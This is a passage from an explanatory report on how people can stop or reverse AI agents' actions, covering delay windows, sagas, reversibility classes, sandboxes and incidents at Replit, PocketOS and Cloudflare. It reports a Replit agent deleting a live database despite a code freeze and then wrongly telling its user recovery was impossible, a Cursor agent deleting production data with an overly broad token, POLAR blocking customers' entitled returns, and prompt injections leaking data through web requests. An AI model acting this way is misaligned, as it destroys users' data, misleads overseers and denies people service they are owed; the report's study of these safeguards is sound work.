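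Article 12 does not require a log to hold the earlier state, a reversal command, the command's deadline or the names of those who may use it. Article 14 separately requires that overseers be able to reverse an output, but Article 12 does not list reversal among the purposes of the logs. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, suggests logging each model output with its metadata and keeping identifiers for datasets and training runs. A clerk with such a log could see that the agent had refunded $240 but would have to look elsewhere for a way to stop the refund.

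*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs also leave out what people do. It proposes recording when authority passes between a person and a system, when someone exercises oversight, how people repair mistakes, and who owns the final decision. Such a log would describe the clerk's override well, including who made it, but the clerk would still need the saved order and the 14:32 deadline to carry out the override.

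## Staged commits: holding or limiting an action before it takes full effect

When the clerk opened decision D-4821 at 14:20, she had twelve minutes left to cancel the refund but could not recall the email. A staged commit gives the clerk time to step in before anything leaves the company. The software prepares the action, then shows it to someone, waits before carrying it out, or tries it on a small scale first. An override at this stage can prevent the whole loss, but staging also delays correct actions.

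### Previews and drafts

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, creates and deletes servers, databases and networks to match a written description. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the "plan" command reads what already exists, compares it with the description and lists the changes Terraform would make. A separate command, "apply", carries them out. On HashiCorp's hosted service, a standard run waits between the two steps until a user confirms it, and if nobody responds, nothing changes, according to *Run modes and options*. Teams can remove the wait by switching on "auto-apply".

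A preview can go out of date if someone changes the system before the apply step. Saving the plan helps because, as HashiCorp notes, Terraform then performs only the changes listed in it. The hosted service also discards a saved plan if another change is applied first. The retailer could do the same with approvals. If a clerk approved "refund $40 and mark the lamp as refunded" for version 3 of the order and a warehouse edit then created version 4, the system would cancel the approval.

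Alexey Grigorev, who founded the course website DataTalks.Club, had this two-step process and still lost a live database in early 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that he was using the coding agent Claude Code to put a second website on the same infrastructure, against the agent's advice. Terraform keeps a state file of what it has already built, and Grigorev forgot to upload it. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify the live systems and erase them instead of some duplicates. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) notes that the backups were also deleted, but Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how the database was eventually recovered.

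Grigorev wrote, "I let Claude Code run terraform plan and then terraform apply", as quoted by a reader in the forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), started by dsr12. The same agent prepared and approved the plan. A person who saw the course database on a list of deletions would probably have stopped. But even a careful reader cannot fully trust a plan based on an incomplete record of what exists.

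Drafts hold a finished piece of work instead of a list of changes. Programmers use pull requests to propose merging new code into a project's shared version, and colleagues can comment on them or reject them. HashiCorp's service can attach a preview to each pull request that shows the reviewer what the new code would do to the servers. If nobody responds, the project moves on, and the draft may no longer be compatible with the current version when someone reads it.

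*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. The engineer uses a mode of Claude Code in which a classifier, rather than a person, checks each command, but still reads every code review the agent writes before colleagues see it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, requires approval before the agent sends emails or chat messages. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are weak evidence of how common such checks are. Still, holding messages for approval makes sense for the refund agent's emails, since nobody can unsend them.

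### Delay windows

With a delay window, the action goes ahead unless someone objects in time, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Gmail, a familiar example, lets the sender choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. This helps with a missing attachment, which people often notice just after pressing "send", but not with a mistake that only the recipient would recognise.

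A delay window also has to cover every route to the action. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses, while working on a test system. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that the agent used an access token with overly broad permissions. Railway, the hosting company, already held deletions made in its web dashboard for 48 hours, but the agent sent its command through the programming interface, which had no delay. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

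### A ten-minute hold on refunds

Suppose the retailer holds each refund, order change and email for ten minutes, and a clerk can cancel all three with one click. At 10,000 decisions a day, about 69 are on hold at any moment, and on average fewer than one of them is wrong.

The hold makes an error easy to stop if a person or software recognises it within ten minutes. A clerk who sees that the message mentions only the lamp can stop the $240 refund before the customer hears of it. Software can compare waiting refunds and catch a second $40 payment for the same complaint. The hold helps most with sudden failures. If a faulty update pushes the error rate to 40% and a clerk notices within ten minutes, cancelling the queue stops about 28 wrong refunds worth $5,600, but it also cancels 41 correct ones that must be redone. The hold doesn't help with an error discovered a week later, when warehouse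 staff notice that a chair is missing.

Whether the hold is worthwhile depends on which refunds are held. The earlier filter picks out 500 doubtful decisions each day, and a clerk who reads them catches 40 of the 50 errors among them. If the clerk reads them after the money has gone and recovers half of each $200 loss, the review saves $4,000 a day. Reading them during the hold saves $8,000. Holding all 10,000 decisions for the extra $4,000 delays 9,900 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a ten-minute delay costs less than about 40 cents per correct refund. Holding just the 500 delays 450 correct refunds, which raises the break-even cost to almost $9. Customers will notice a ten-minute delay if they are waiting at the checkout to spend store credit, but not if their bank takes days to process the refund.

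Stripe's half-hour cancellation period already gives card payments some of this protection, but by the time someone cancels a payment, the agent has changed the order and sent the email.

Batching reduces the clerk's interruptions but not the reading. The 500 doubtful refunds arrive about three minutes apart and take 4.2 hours a day to read, at 30 seconds each. If turning to the queue takes another 20 seconds each time, handling them one by one takes 6.9 hours. Visiting every eight minutes, with about three cases waiting, takes 5.2 hours. Visiting every ten minutes would be too late for some cases, because a refund that arrived just after one visit would go out as the next began. Batches also put similar cases side by side, which might help a clerk notice that the agent misreads orders with several items, but they make an "approve all" button tempting.

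The retailer still has to decide what happens when the clerk is at lunch. If the timer releases everything, about 21 doubtful refunds go out each hour, two of them wrong, for a loss of around $400. The retailer could instead hold the doubtful refunds until someone reviews them and release the rest. That turns the delay window into an approval queue for 5% of decisions, and some customers will wait much longer than ten minutes.

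### Two-phase commit and outside services

When the hold ends, the software has to send three actions to three systems, and any of them may fail. Two-phase commit is a standard database method for making several changes happen together or not at all. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes the steps. One participant prepares its part and tells a coordinator, which asks the others to prepare. Each participant saves what it needs to finish later and replies that it is ready. Once all have replied, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells them to go ahead. If a reply doesn't come in time, it tells them to abort. With N participants, this takes 3N − 1 messages in the normal case, or eight for three systems.

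If the coordinator fails after all the participants have prepared, they cannot tell whether it decided to commit or abort, and they may have to wait until someone repairs it. Gray and Lamport's alternative uses several coordinators and can make progress as long as a majority of them are working.

*It's Time to Move on from Two Phase Commit* (2019) lists Oracle, PostgreSQL and Google's Cloud Spanner among the many products that use two-phase commit or a variant. Inside one database system, the same operator can usually repair both the coordinator and the participants, but an outside service has its own operator. Helland explains in *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* that applications often have to cross trust boundaries, platforms and operational zones, and that developers rarely attempt distributed transactions across more than a few computers. If a payment company joined a retailer's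 transaction and the retailer's server failed, the company would have to keep the money reserved until the server recovered. Microsoft adds that even within one company, the usual database guarantees don't carry over directly to services that each manage their own data.

Companies instead use tentative operations, as Helland describes. For example, a hotel reserves an amount on a guest's card and later charges or releases it. Reserving the amount works much like the prepare step, but the reservation normally expires if the hotel never follows up. The retailer can also get part of the benefit by storing all three actions in its own database until the hold ends, so that cancelling them takes a single local change. When the hold ends, it can send the actions one at a time, with the email last so that the customer doesn't receive confirmation of a refund that failed.

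### Shadow running and progressive rollout

A new version of the refund agent could mishandle every future refund, so the retailer has reason to stage the version as well as its individual decisions. In shadow running, the new version receives real cases and records what it would do, while the old version still handles them. This can last for weeks. Whoever is responsible for the launch can reject the new version, and if nobody responds, it never acts.

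Shadow running saves reviewers time because they can concentrate on cases where the two versions disagree. If the versions differ on 2% of cases, reviewers have 200 a day to read, which takes 1.7 hours. This method doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, or errors that arise from acting, such as paying twice after a lost connection, because the shadow version never sends a payment.

In a progressive rollout, the new version handles a small share of traffic at first, and that share then grows. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, releases software this way. Its *Code Orange* (2025) describes a release that goes first to employees, then to free users and then to growing percentages of customers. Each team must define in advance how it will measure success, what the stages are and what steps to take if something fails.

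One health measure in *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, is the share of requests that returned a server error over ten minutes, with a target below 0.1%. The system uses such measures to continue, pause or revert the release, often before any engineer knows which service broke. If nobody responds and the measures stay healthy, the rollout continues. Engineers test the system on data from past incidents to see how quickly it would have reacted, which is similar to shadow running on old cases.

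Refund errors are much harder to measure than server errors. If the retailer gives a new version 1% of its traffic, or 100 decisions a day, and the version gets 40% wrong, the first day's loss is $8,000 instead of $800,000, and staff should notice within hours. But if the error rate only doubles from 1% to 2%, the trial produces two errors a day instead of one. Staff would need a week or two to be fairly confident of the difference, even if someone identified every wrong refund immediately.

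### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's gradual releases did not cover its configuration, the settings and data files that control how its software behaves. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that at 11:05 UTC engineers began changing access permissions on a database cluster, one part at a time. Every five minutes, a query on that cluster produced a file for Bot Management, a product whose machine-learning model estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. The query did not specify a database, and on the updated parts of the cluster it began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits that the model uses, but the duplicates pushed it above 200, the limit in the software that routes traffic. That software crashed when it read the longer file.

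Cloudflare rolled out the database change gradually, but the resulting file went to every machine on the network, and nobody had a chance to reject it. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster had run the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down too.

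Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the trigger. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and at 14:30 they sent out an older one that restored most traffic. Understanding the fault took about two of the three hours before most traffic was restored, although the override only required putting back an old file. The last services recovered at 17:06.

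Cloudflare's configuration system was fast so that its defences could change as quickly as bots change tactics. After a second outage with a similar pattern on 5 December, Cloudflare concluded in its December plan that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. It promised to put configuration through the same stages as software.

Part of that work caused another outage on 20 February 2026, as *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup task that was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted on the network. A bug made it request all customers' blocks and begin deleting them. Because the task worked through the list gradually, an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Repairs took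 another four hours, partly because the planned system for returning quickly to a saved state was not yet running.

### Snapstone

Cloudflare finished the replacement in April 2026 and announced it on 1 May in *Code Orange* (2026). Its central component is Snapstone. A team defines a unit of configuration, which can be a single setting or a data file like the one that failed in November. Snapstone packages a change to that unit, releases it to a small part of the network, and monitors health measures as the release grows. If they worsen, it automatically restores the previous configuration. Cloudflare says teams could build such a process before, but this took considerable effort and the results were inconsistent.

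Cloudflare also changed how its software handles a bad file that gets through. Software that cannot read a new file should keep using the old one. If there is no old file, Bot Management should let traffic pass. Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and updates reach free customers first. One of these services started more than 50 deployments in a week, so the stages do not prevent frequent releases.

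Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible because a crash shows up in error rates within minutes. But in its announcement, Cloudflare doesn't report how many bad changes Snapstone has stopped or how many good ones it has reversed by mistake, and says only that "most" internal configuration changes now go out gradually. An automatic rollback is not an override, because no person decides whether to make it. It reduces the need for overrides where software can measure the harm, but people still have to catch the faults that health measures miss.

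### Rubber-stamping a later queue

When a hold's only safeguard is a person reading each item, it can simply move careless approval to a later queue. A clerk who approves refunds without reading them may also let a ten-minute timer run out without reading them. If the clerk skims the 500 doubtful refunds and catches 10% of the errors instead of 80%, the extra saving from the hold falls from $4,000 a day to $500. Holding all refunds would then be worthwhile only if the delay cost less than about 5 cents per correct refund.

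A later queue can still improve decisions if it gives the reviewer new information or less to read. For example, ten minutes after the first decision, a duplicate request may have arrived or the error rate may have jumped. A rollout produces evidence that did not exist before the release, and people can use it without reading every case. Grigorev's preview would also have provided useful information, but nobody looked at it before the agent went ahead.

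Staging can also make rubber-stamping worse if the first reviewer relies on the second to catch mistakes and the second assumes the first has already looked. The retailer can check for this by auditing a sample of refunds that went through the hold. If clerks cancel wrong refunds no more often than correct ones, their review adds nothing, and the retailer should change what the clerks are shown or stop making customers wait for the review.

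## Reversing an action after it has taken effect

Clerks will miss some wrong refunds during the hold, and then they have to deal with the effects on the order database, the payment company and the customer. They can reverse some of these exactly, such as the change to the order if nobody has edited it since. They can only compensate for the rest. If the customer pays back $200, the totals are correct, but the customer has spent time on the retailer's mistake, and the accounts show a $240 refund and a $200 payment instead of one $40 refund.

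Exact restoration is usually easier to check than compensation, because software can compare the restored order with the saved copy. With compensation, someone has to judge whether the result is good enough, and the customer and the retailer may disagree.

### Sagas

The standard method for organising compensation comes from database research. Long transactions hold on to database resources and delay shorter ones. To address this, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction commits separately, so other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions amend the effects of those that did.

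*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the method to AI agents. It pairs each step, T1 to Tn, with a compensating action, C1 to Cn. If step 4 fails, the software runs C3, C2 and C1, in that order. Working backwards is the safe order when later steps depend on earlier ones. The paper's example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outbound flight, and pays any cancellation fees.

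The refund from decision D-4821 would make a saga of three steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the lamp and chair as returned | Restore version 3 of the order |
| 2 | Refund $240 | Cancel the refund by 14:32, afterwards recover $200 |
| 3 | Email the customer | Send a correction |

If the payment company rejects the refund at step 2, the software restores the order and the customer never hears about it. If the mail server is down at step 3, a strict saga would cancel the refund and restore the order, even when the refund was correct. It would be better to resend the email later, so the retailer has to decide which failures should trigger a reversal.

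An override differs from both cases because every step succeeded, but the agent requested the wrong thing. The clerk can still use the same compensating actions, but working backwards as usual would mean sending the correction email first, before anyone knew whether the $200 was recoverable. It is better to handle the refund first and the email last, as the clerk did at 14:20.

The correction may also come too late. If the first email said that the retailer had registered the chair as returned, the customer might have given it away before the correction arrived. A compensating action offsets only the effects its designer foresaw, which probably didn't include the customer giving away the chair.

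### Five classes of reversibility

Before an agent acts, it would help to know how much of the action a clerk could undo. Waghmare and Sufi, whose ratings of agent tools were discussed earlier, sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What recovery is possible | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed, as when an agent reads an order | Act |
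| R1, restorable | Exact restoration | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

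Exact restoration requires that someone recorded the full earlier state, that whoever restores it already has the authority to write it back without involving another person, and that nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. The agent's order edit belongs in R1 only if the retailer saved version 3, the agent's account is allowed to restore it, and the customer has not seen "returned" on the order page.

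The refund is R2 at best, because the payment company has acted on it. If the budget for R2 actions limited each refund to $50, the agent could pay the correct $40 on its own but would have to ask before paying $240.

The email is R4 because it deliberately delivers content to an outsider. Under the suggested policy, the agent could not send any of its emails without approval, so a clerk would again have to review all 10,000 decisions a day. But if the order software sent its own notice whenever a refund went out, under the rules the notice would count as incidental and only the refund would be rated, even though the customer would read much the same message. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

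They applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They rated 333 tools R0 (changes nothing) and 115 R4 (irreversible), with the other 88 in the three classes between. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are R4. These figures count each tool once, so they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions. Irreversible commands were rare in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied.

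The ratings are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry. They matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry rated R0 or R4, the two extremes, but for only 17 of the 80 tools in between. Sufi confirmed one of the 31 tools in R1, where an agent may act without asking, and moved the other 30 to a more severe class. Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches on an AI's suggestion, so the review doesn't show which set is right, but it suggests that people will struggle to agree on which actions are safe to leave to an agent.

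The same action can be reversible in one situation and not in another. The registry rates a Git commit, which saves a set of changes to a project's history, as R1. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the documented undo worked for ordinary commits, but when a commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo lost the record that a merge had been in progress. Waghmare and Sufi also typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Text from a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from a rich editor came back in none of the three.

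### Whether the classes reduce approvals

An agent that can tell reversible actions from irreversible ones should need to ask for approval less often. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They worked out when their software would have asked a person for approval, and compared this with a simple rule of asking before every write.

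Some of the runs contained prompt injections, instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads. In 29 runs, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action. The simple rule would have required a human check before 18 of these actions, and their software before all 29. The extra 11 all came from treating web visits as possible leaks, since an agent can give data away in the address it requests. When they counted web visits as ordinary reading, the software's total fell to 18. The gain therefore came from one rule about the web, not from grading how reversible each action was.

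In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have made 1,904 requests and the simple rule 1,895. Grading the actions did not reduce the number of requests, apparently because almost every write in these tasks was graded R2 or above. Saving a copy of each private file before the agent added to it turned those edits into R1 actions, but this removed only one request. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption.

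The recordings covered work such as banking, travel booking and customer service, where most changes affect someone outside. An agent that mainly edits files might do much better. The replay also couldn't show how people would have answered the requests or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### When someone else has changed the record since

Other people can work between the steps of a saga, so they can see and build on a change that a clerk later reverses. Suppose the agent's edit created version 4 of the order at 14:02, and a warehouse worker added a delivery note at 14:10, creating version 5. At 14:20 the clerk wants to remove the agent's mistake.

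Overwriting the current version with version 3 would also erase the delivery note. The condition in the log entry, to restore version 3 only if version 4 is still current, prevents this, but the clerk then has to fix the mistake by hand. A third method, the three-way merge, identifies what the agent changed between versions 3 and 4 and what the warehouse changed between versions 4 and 5, then reverses the agent's changes and keeps the warehouse's. If both changed the same part, the merge stops and the clerk decides.

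Waghmare and Sufi tried the three methods on small text files. Each result was the same for all four files they used.

| After the agent's edit, a colleague | Restore unconditionally | Restore if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the colleague's |
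| edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

The same problem appeared in other kinds of software. An agent created a database table, a colleague added a row, and the undo deleted both. The database then matched its original state, so the undo would have passed a check against the saved copy. In Git, a colleague made a commit after the agent's, and an instruction to undo the latest commit then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file survived on disk.

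A guard can be as simple as having the software restore a single database value only if the current value is still what the agent wrote. In the tests, this guard restored the old value when the colleague had changed a different row, and made no change when the colleague had changed the same row.

These were hand-picked cases in which one edit followed another. They don't show how often later edits occur, or what happens when an edit arrives during a restoration. A merge also compares text, not meaning. If the warehouse worker had booked a van to collect the chair because the order said "returned", the merge would keep the booking because it is in a separate field, and the van would go out for a chair that nobody was returning. The longer an error stands, the more actions like this are based on it, so a retailer that wants reversals to be easy has another reason to find errors early.

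### Building recovery into an agent

Three research systems build recovery into the agent's own software. POLAR looks for a way to undo each action before taking it, STRATUS tries a repair and undoes it if things get worse, and SagaLLM runs compensating actions after a step fails.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a hand-written description of which tools reverse which, and how completely. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR uses this description and the current database to try to assemble a sequence of actions that would reverse the change. Each reversing action gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse can score 1, a cancellation with a fee scores somewhat less, and an action with outside effects scores 0. The sequence's score is the lowest of these, and POLAR blocks the agent's change if that score is below 0.80.

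Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models. On retail tasks, it fell for five of the six, including a drop from 0.455 to 0.213 for gpt-oss-120B, one of the two stronger models. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times. Customers can be entitled to return an item, and a refund service that used POLAR in this way would turn many of them away.

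Even the airline gains may have little to do with POLAR's search for ways to reverse an action. None of the airline tools described has an exact inverse, so when Kang and colleagues accepted only exact inverses, POLAR blocked almost every change. One model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules. Perhaps the right answer in many of the airline tasks was to change nothing. POLAR also never carries out the reversals it finds, so the tests don't show that those reversals work. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the user instead of refusing, which would suit everyday overrides better, but they withheld its results because their records conflicted.

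*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. The agents that detect and diagnose faults have read-only access. A third agent carries out repairs of up to 20 commands each. It records the current state, runs the commands, then measures the fault's severity by adding up alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. If the total is higher than before, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. Otherwise, the repair stays in place. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 22 during the repair but ends at 11, so the repair is kept. In another, it rises from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

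With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 test problems when it could undo a failed attempt and retry. It solved three when it could retry but had to continue from wherever the failed attempt had left things, and two without retries. The sample is small, but the large gap suggests that undo makes second attempts much more useful. Problems took an average of 13.5 minutes with retries and just over one minute without.

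STRATUS allows a command only if it can reverse it, and sometimes it makes a command reversible first. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Many other systems could copy this simple technique. The undo also assumes that only one agent writes at a time. STRATUS can enforce this among its own agents, but the undo could still erase a later edit by an engineer working on the same servers. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems. At the refund desk, STRATUS's rule would also commit a mistaken refund, because no alert goes off when a customer receives $200 too much.

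SagaLLM records, outside the model, what each agent did, why, what depends on it and how to compensate for it. Separate agents, each given only a small amount of text, check new plans against this record. When a step fails, the software follows the dependencies to find which other steps it must compensate for, then replans only the affected part.

Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models on planning problems. In one, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver set out for the airport at 1:00, although he had been there since 12:40. SagaLLM's fixed record of past actions prevents this kind of mistake. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, but they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible. They describe individual plans instead of counting how often compensation succeeded.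 The five travel bookings only illustrate the design and were not tested. The paper therefore supports keeping the record outside the model more strongly than it supports automatic compensation.

All three systems require someone to work out in advance how to reverse each type of action. POLAR does not measure how long its description took to write. Writing one might take an afternoon for a refund agent with three types of action, but a general office assistant can use hundreds of types.

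### The agent's memory and the outside world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's internal state from the state of the world. The internal state is the text the model works from, including its instructions, its reasoning and the results it has received. Software can always cut this text back to an earlier point. The state of the world includes the order, the money and the customer's inbox, and software can restore only parts of it.

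Rewinding an agent without also reversing its actions causes trouble. Suppose the clerk returns the agent to the moment before it misread the message, but the $240 refund stands. The agent no longer remembers paying anything and may pay another $40. Whoever rewinds an agent has to tell it which of its actions are still in effect.

Zhai and colleagues study users who change their request while the agent is working. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and can't be exactly undone. It rewinds the agent to just before that action, reverses or compensates for everything done since that point, and makes a new plan. If the clerk tells the refund agent that only the lamp was broken, the agent keeps what it learned from the order history and the refund policy, and redoes everything from the refund onwards. Zhai and colleagues prove that restarting there minimizes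 the total of compensation and wasted work, if going further back never reduces either. The proof follows almost directly from these assumptions.

They argue that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility", because a better model can't unsend an email. For a company, this means better tools may make overrides easier where a better model would not. For instance, if a payment tool can reserve money before sending it, every model that uses the tool has an extra chance to cancel the payment.

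In simulated tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, the method threw away 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting from scratch. An AI judge scored the results of the two approaches at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, respectively, which is not a significant difference, and scored ignoring the user's change at 1.99. Starting from scratch also required 3.44 reversals or compensations per run, compared with 0.78 for the method. In real work, each of these could be a cancelled booking or an apology.

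The savings were smaller by other measures. The method took 27.6 steps in total, against 30.2 for a restart, and it processed about 17% more text. The test also favoured the method somewhat, because every change of mind contradicted the first action that needed compensation. In the one run the paper traces step by step, the change came straight after that action, so there was only one action to undo. A user who changed their mind an hour later would leave far more to reverse. With a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, the method scored only 0.03 points higher than carrying on without undoing anything.

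*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, finds that the evidence for agent rollback and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. It cites only one study of agent applications in production.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In one well-known case from real use, the outcome depended on whether the user believed a reversal was possible. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts and runs software projects. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted the live database. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent generated a reply confirming the deletion. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's statement that it had "destroyed months of work".

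Lemkin then asked about getting the data back. According to Lemkin's posts of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent said that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Replit's instructions support Lemkin's account. The Stack quotes a passage in which Replit says that a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and reverts "any database changes". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and described restoring them as "one-click".

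Lemkin's own post is the best evidence, and it leaves little doubt that the built-in rollback feature worked, but some news reports describe the recovery differently. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says that the changes could not be rolled back, repeating the agent's mistaken claim. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which could simply mean that Lemkin started the rollback instead of the agent. Vanlightly's *Remediation* also describes it that way.

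Nobody has established why the agent gave the wrong answer. Fortune reports Lemkin's view that it either made the answer up or didn't know about the feature. Either way, the answer implied that r, the share of the loss that an override could save, was zero. Under the threshold formula, an override would then not be worth even one click. Lemkin lost little by trying anyway, but a user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand.

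According to the passage in The Stack, the rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's edits and the conversation with the agent. Restoring a whole workspace is the least selective way to handle the later-writer problem. It made sense for Lemkin, who had lost an entire database, but it would be a poor way to fix one bad record.

Masad announced that Replit would separate development and live databases, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent only plans. Separating the databases makes this kind of deletion much less likely. None of the three changes, as Masad described them, stops an agent from giving a wrong answer about what the user can recover. Replit could list the available checkpoints from its own backup records next to the agent's reply, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's answer.

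## Sandboxes and checkpoints for AI agents

Replit's plan to separate development databases from live ones would make many reversals unnecessary. An agent that works on a copy changes nothing outside it, so a person can reject the work by discarding the copy.

Suppose the retailer asks its agent to correct the return status of 3,000 old orders. The agent takes 20 minutes and gets 400 of them wrong. On the live database, a clerk would have to find the 400 and restore each one without erasing anyone's later edits. If the agent had worked on a branch, a separate version of the database that starts out identical to the live one, the clerk could discard the branch. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small database for agents, describes this as returning to the earlier state "at no cleanup cost". With a branch, r in the threshold formula is 1 and c is close to zero.

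The clerk also doesn't need to find all 400 errors. A random sample of 20 orders would contain at least one error 94% of the time and would take ten minutes to read. The main drawback of dropping the branch is that the agent has to redo the 2,600 good corrections.

### Branches and the merge

A database branch is a copy that shares unchanged data with its parent, as *BranchBench* (2026) explains, so it needs little extra storage. But *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that many products took seconds or minutes to create a branch, because their designers expected people to create a few long-lived ones. A one-minute wait is acceptable for a 20-minute job. But if the retailer made a branch for each of its 10,000 daily decisions, and each took a minute to create, that would add up to 167 hours of processing a day.

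Programmers have long used branches for code, and some companies now also give each agent a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does this for its cloud agents. Each agent tests its changes in its own machine and returns a pull request. According to Anthropic (2026), these agents produce more than 30% of the pull requests that Cursor merges internally. That figure shows that the method works at scale, but not how many pull requests Cursor's engineers reject.

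Merging commits the agent's work to the live database or the shared code. It is also the last point at which a person can reject the work with almost no effort, so a careless merge wastes most of the benefit of using a copy. If the warehouse has edited some of the 3,000 orders in the meantime, the merge also has to reconcile the two sets of changes. *BranchBench* tested single tasks with nobody else using the database, so its results don't show how well this reconciliation works.

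Some actions affect systems that cannot be copied. A retailer can branch its order database, for example, but not a customer's bank account or inbox. For actions that affect these, the agent can only prepare a draft, which other software sends after the branch is merged.

### File, network and credential limits

A copy protects the original only if the agent can't reach the original. Sandboxes block that access. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands that Claude Code runs on a user's computer can by default read most files but write only inside the current project folder, and they can connect only to approved internet domains. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program that a command starts.

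The file and network limits depend on each other. If an attacker misleads an agent that has open network access, the agent could send private files to the attacker. Without file limits, the agent could change system files to get around the network limits.

In this kind of sandbox, the agent edits the user's real project folder, not a copy. Anthropic warns that isolation doesn't protect code in a folder the agent can write to, so the user also needs a branch or a saved version. By default, the sandbox in Zed, a code editor, also stops agents from writing to the folder that holds the project's version history, which the user may need to undo the agent's work.

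Credentials need limits too, as the overly broad access token in the PocketOS deletion showed. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the cloud version of Claude Code never receives the user's real credentials for the code-hosting service. Instead, it uses a restricted credential with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its requests. The proxy checks that the agent is sending code only to its assigned branch, then adds the real credential. The retailer could give its agent a credential that lets it create draft refunds but not send them.

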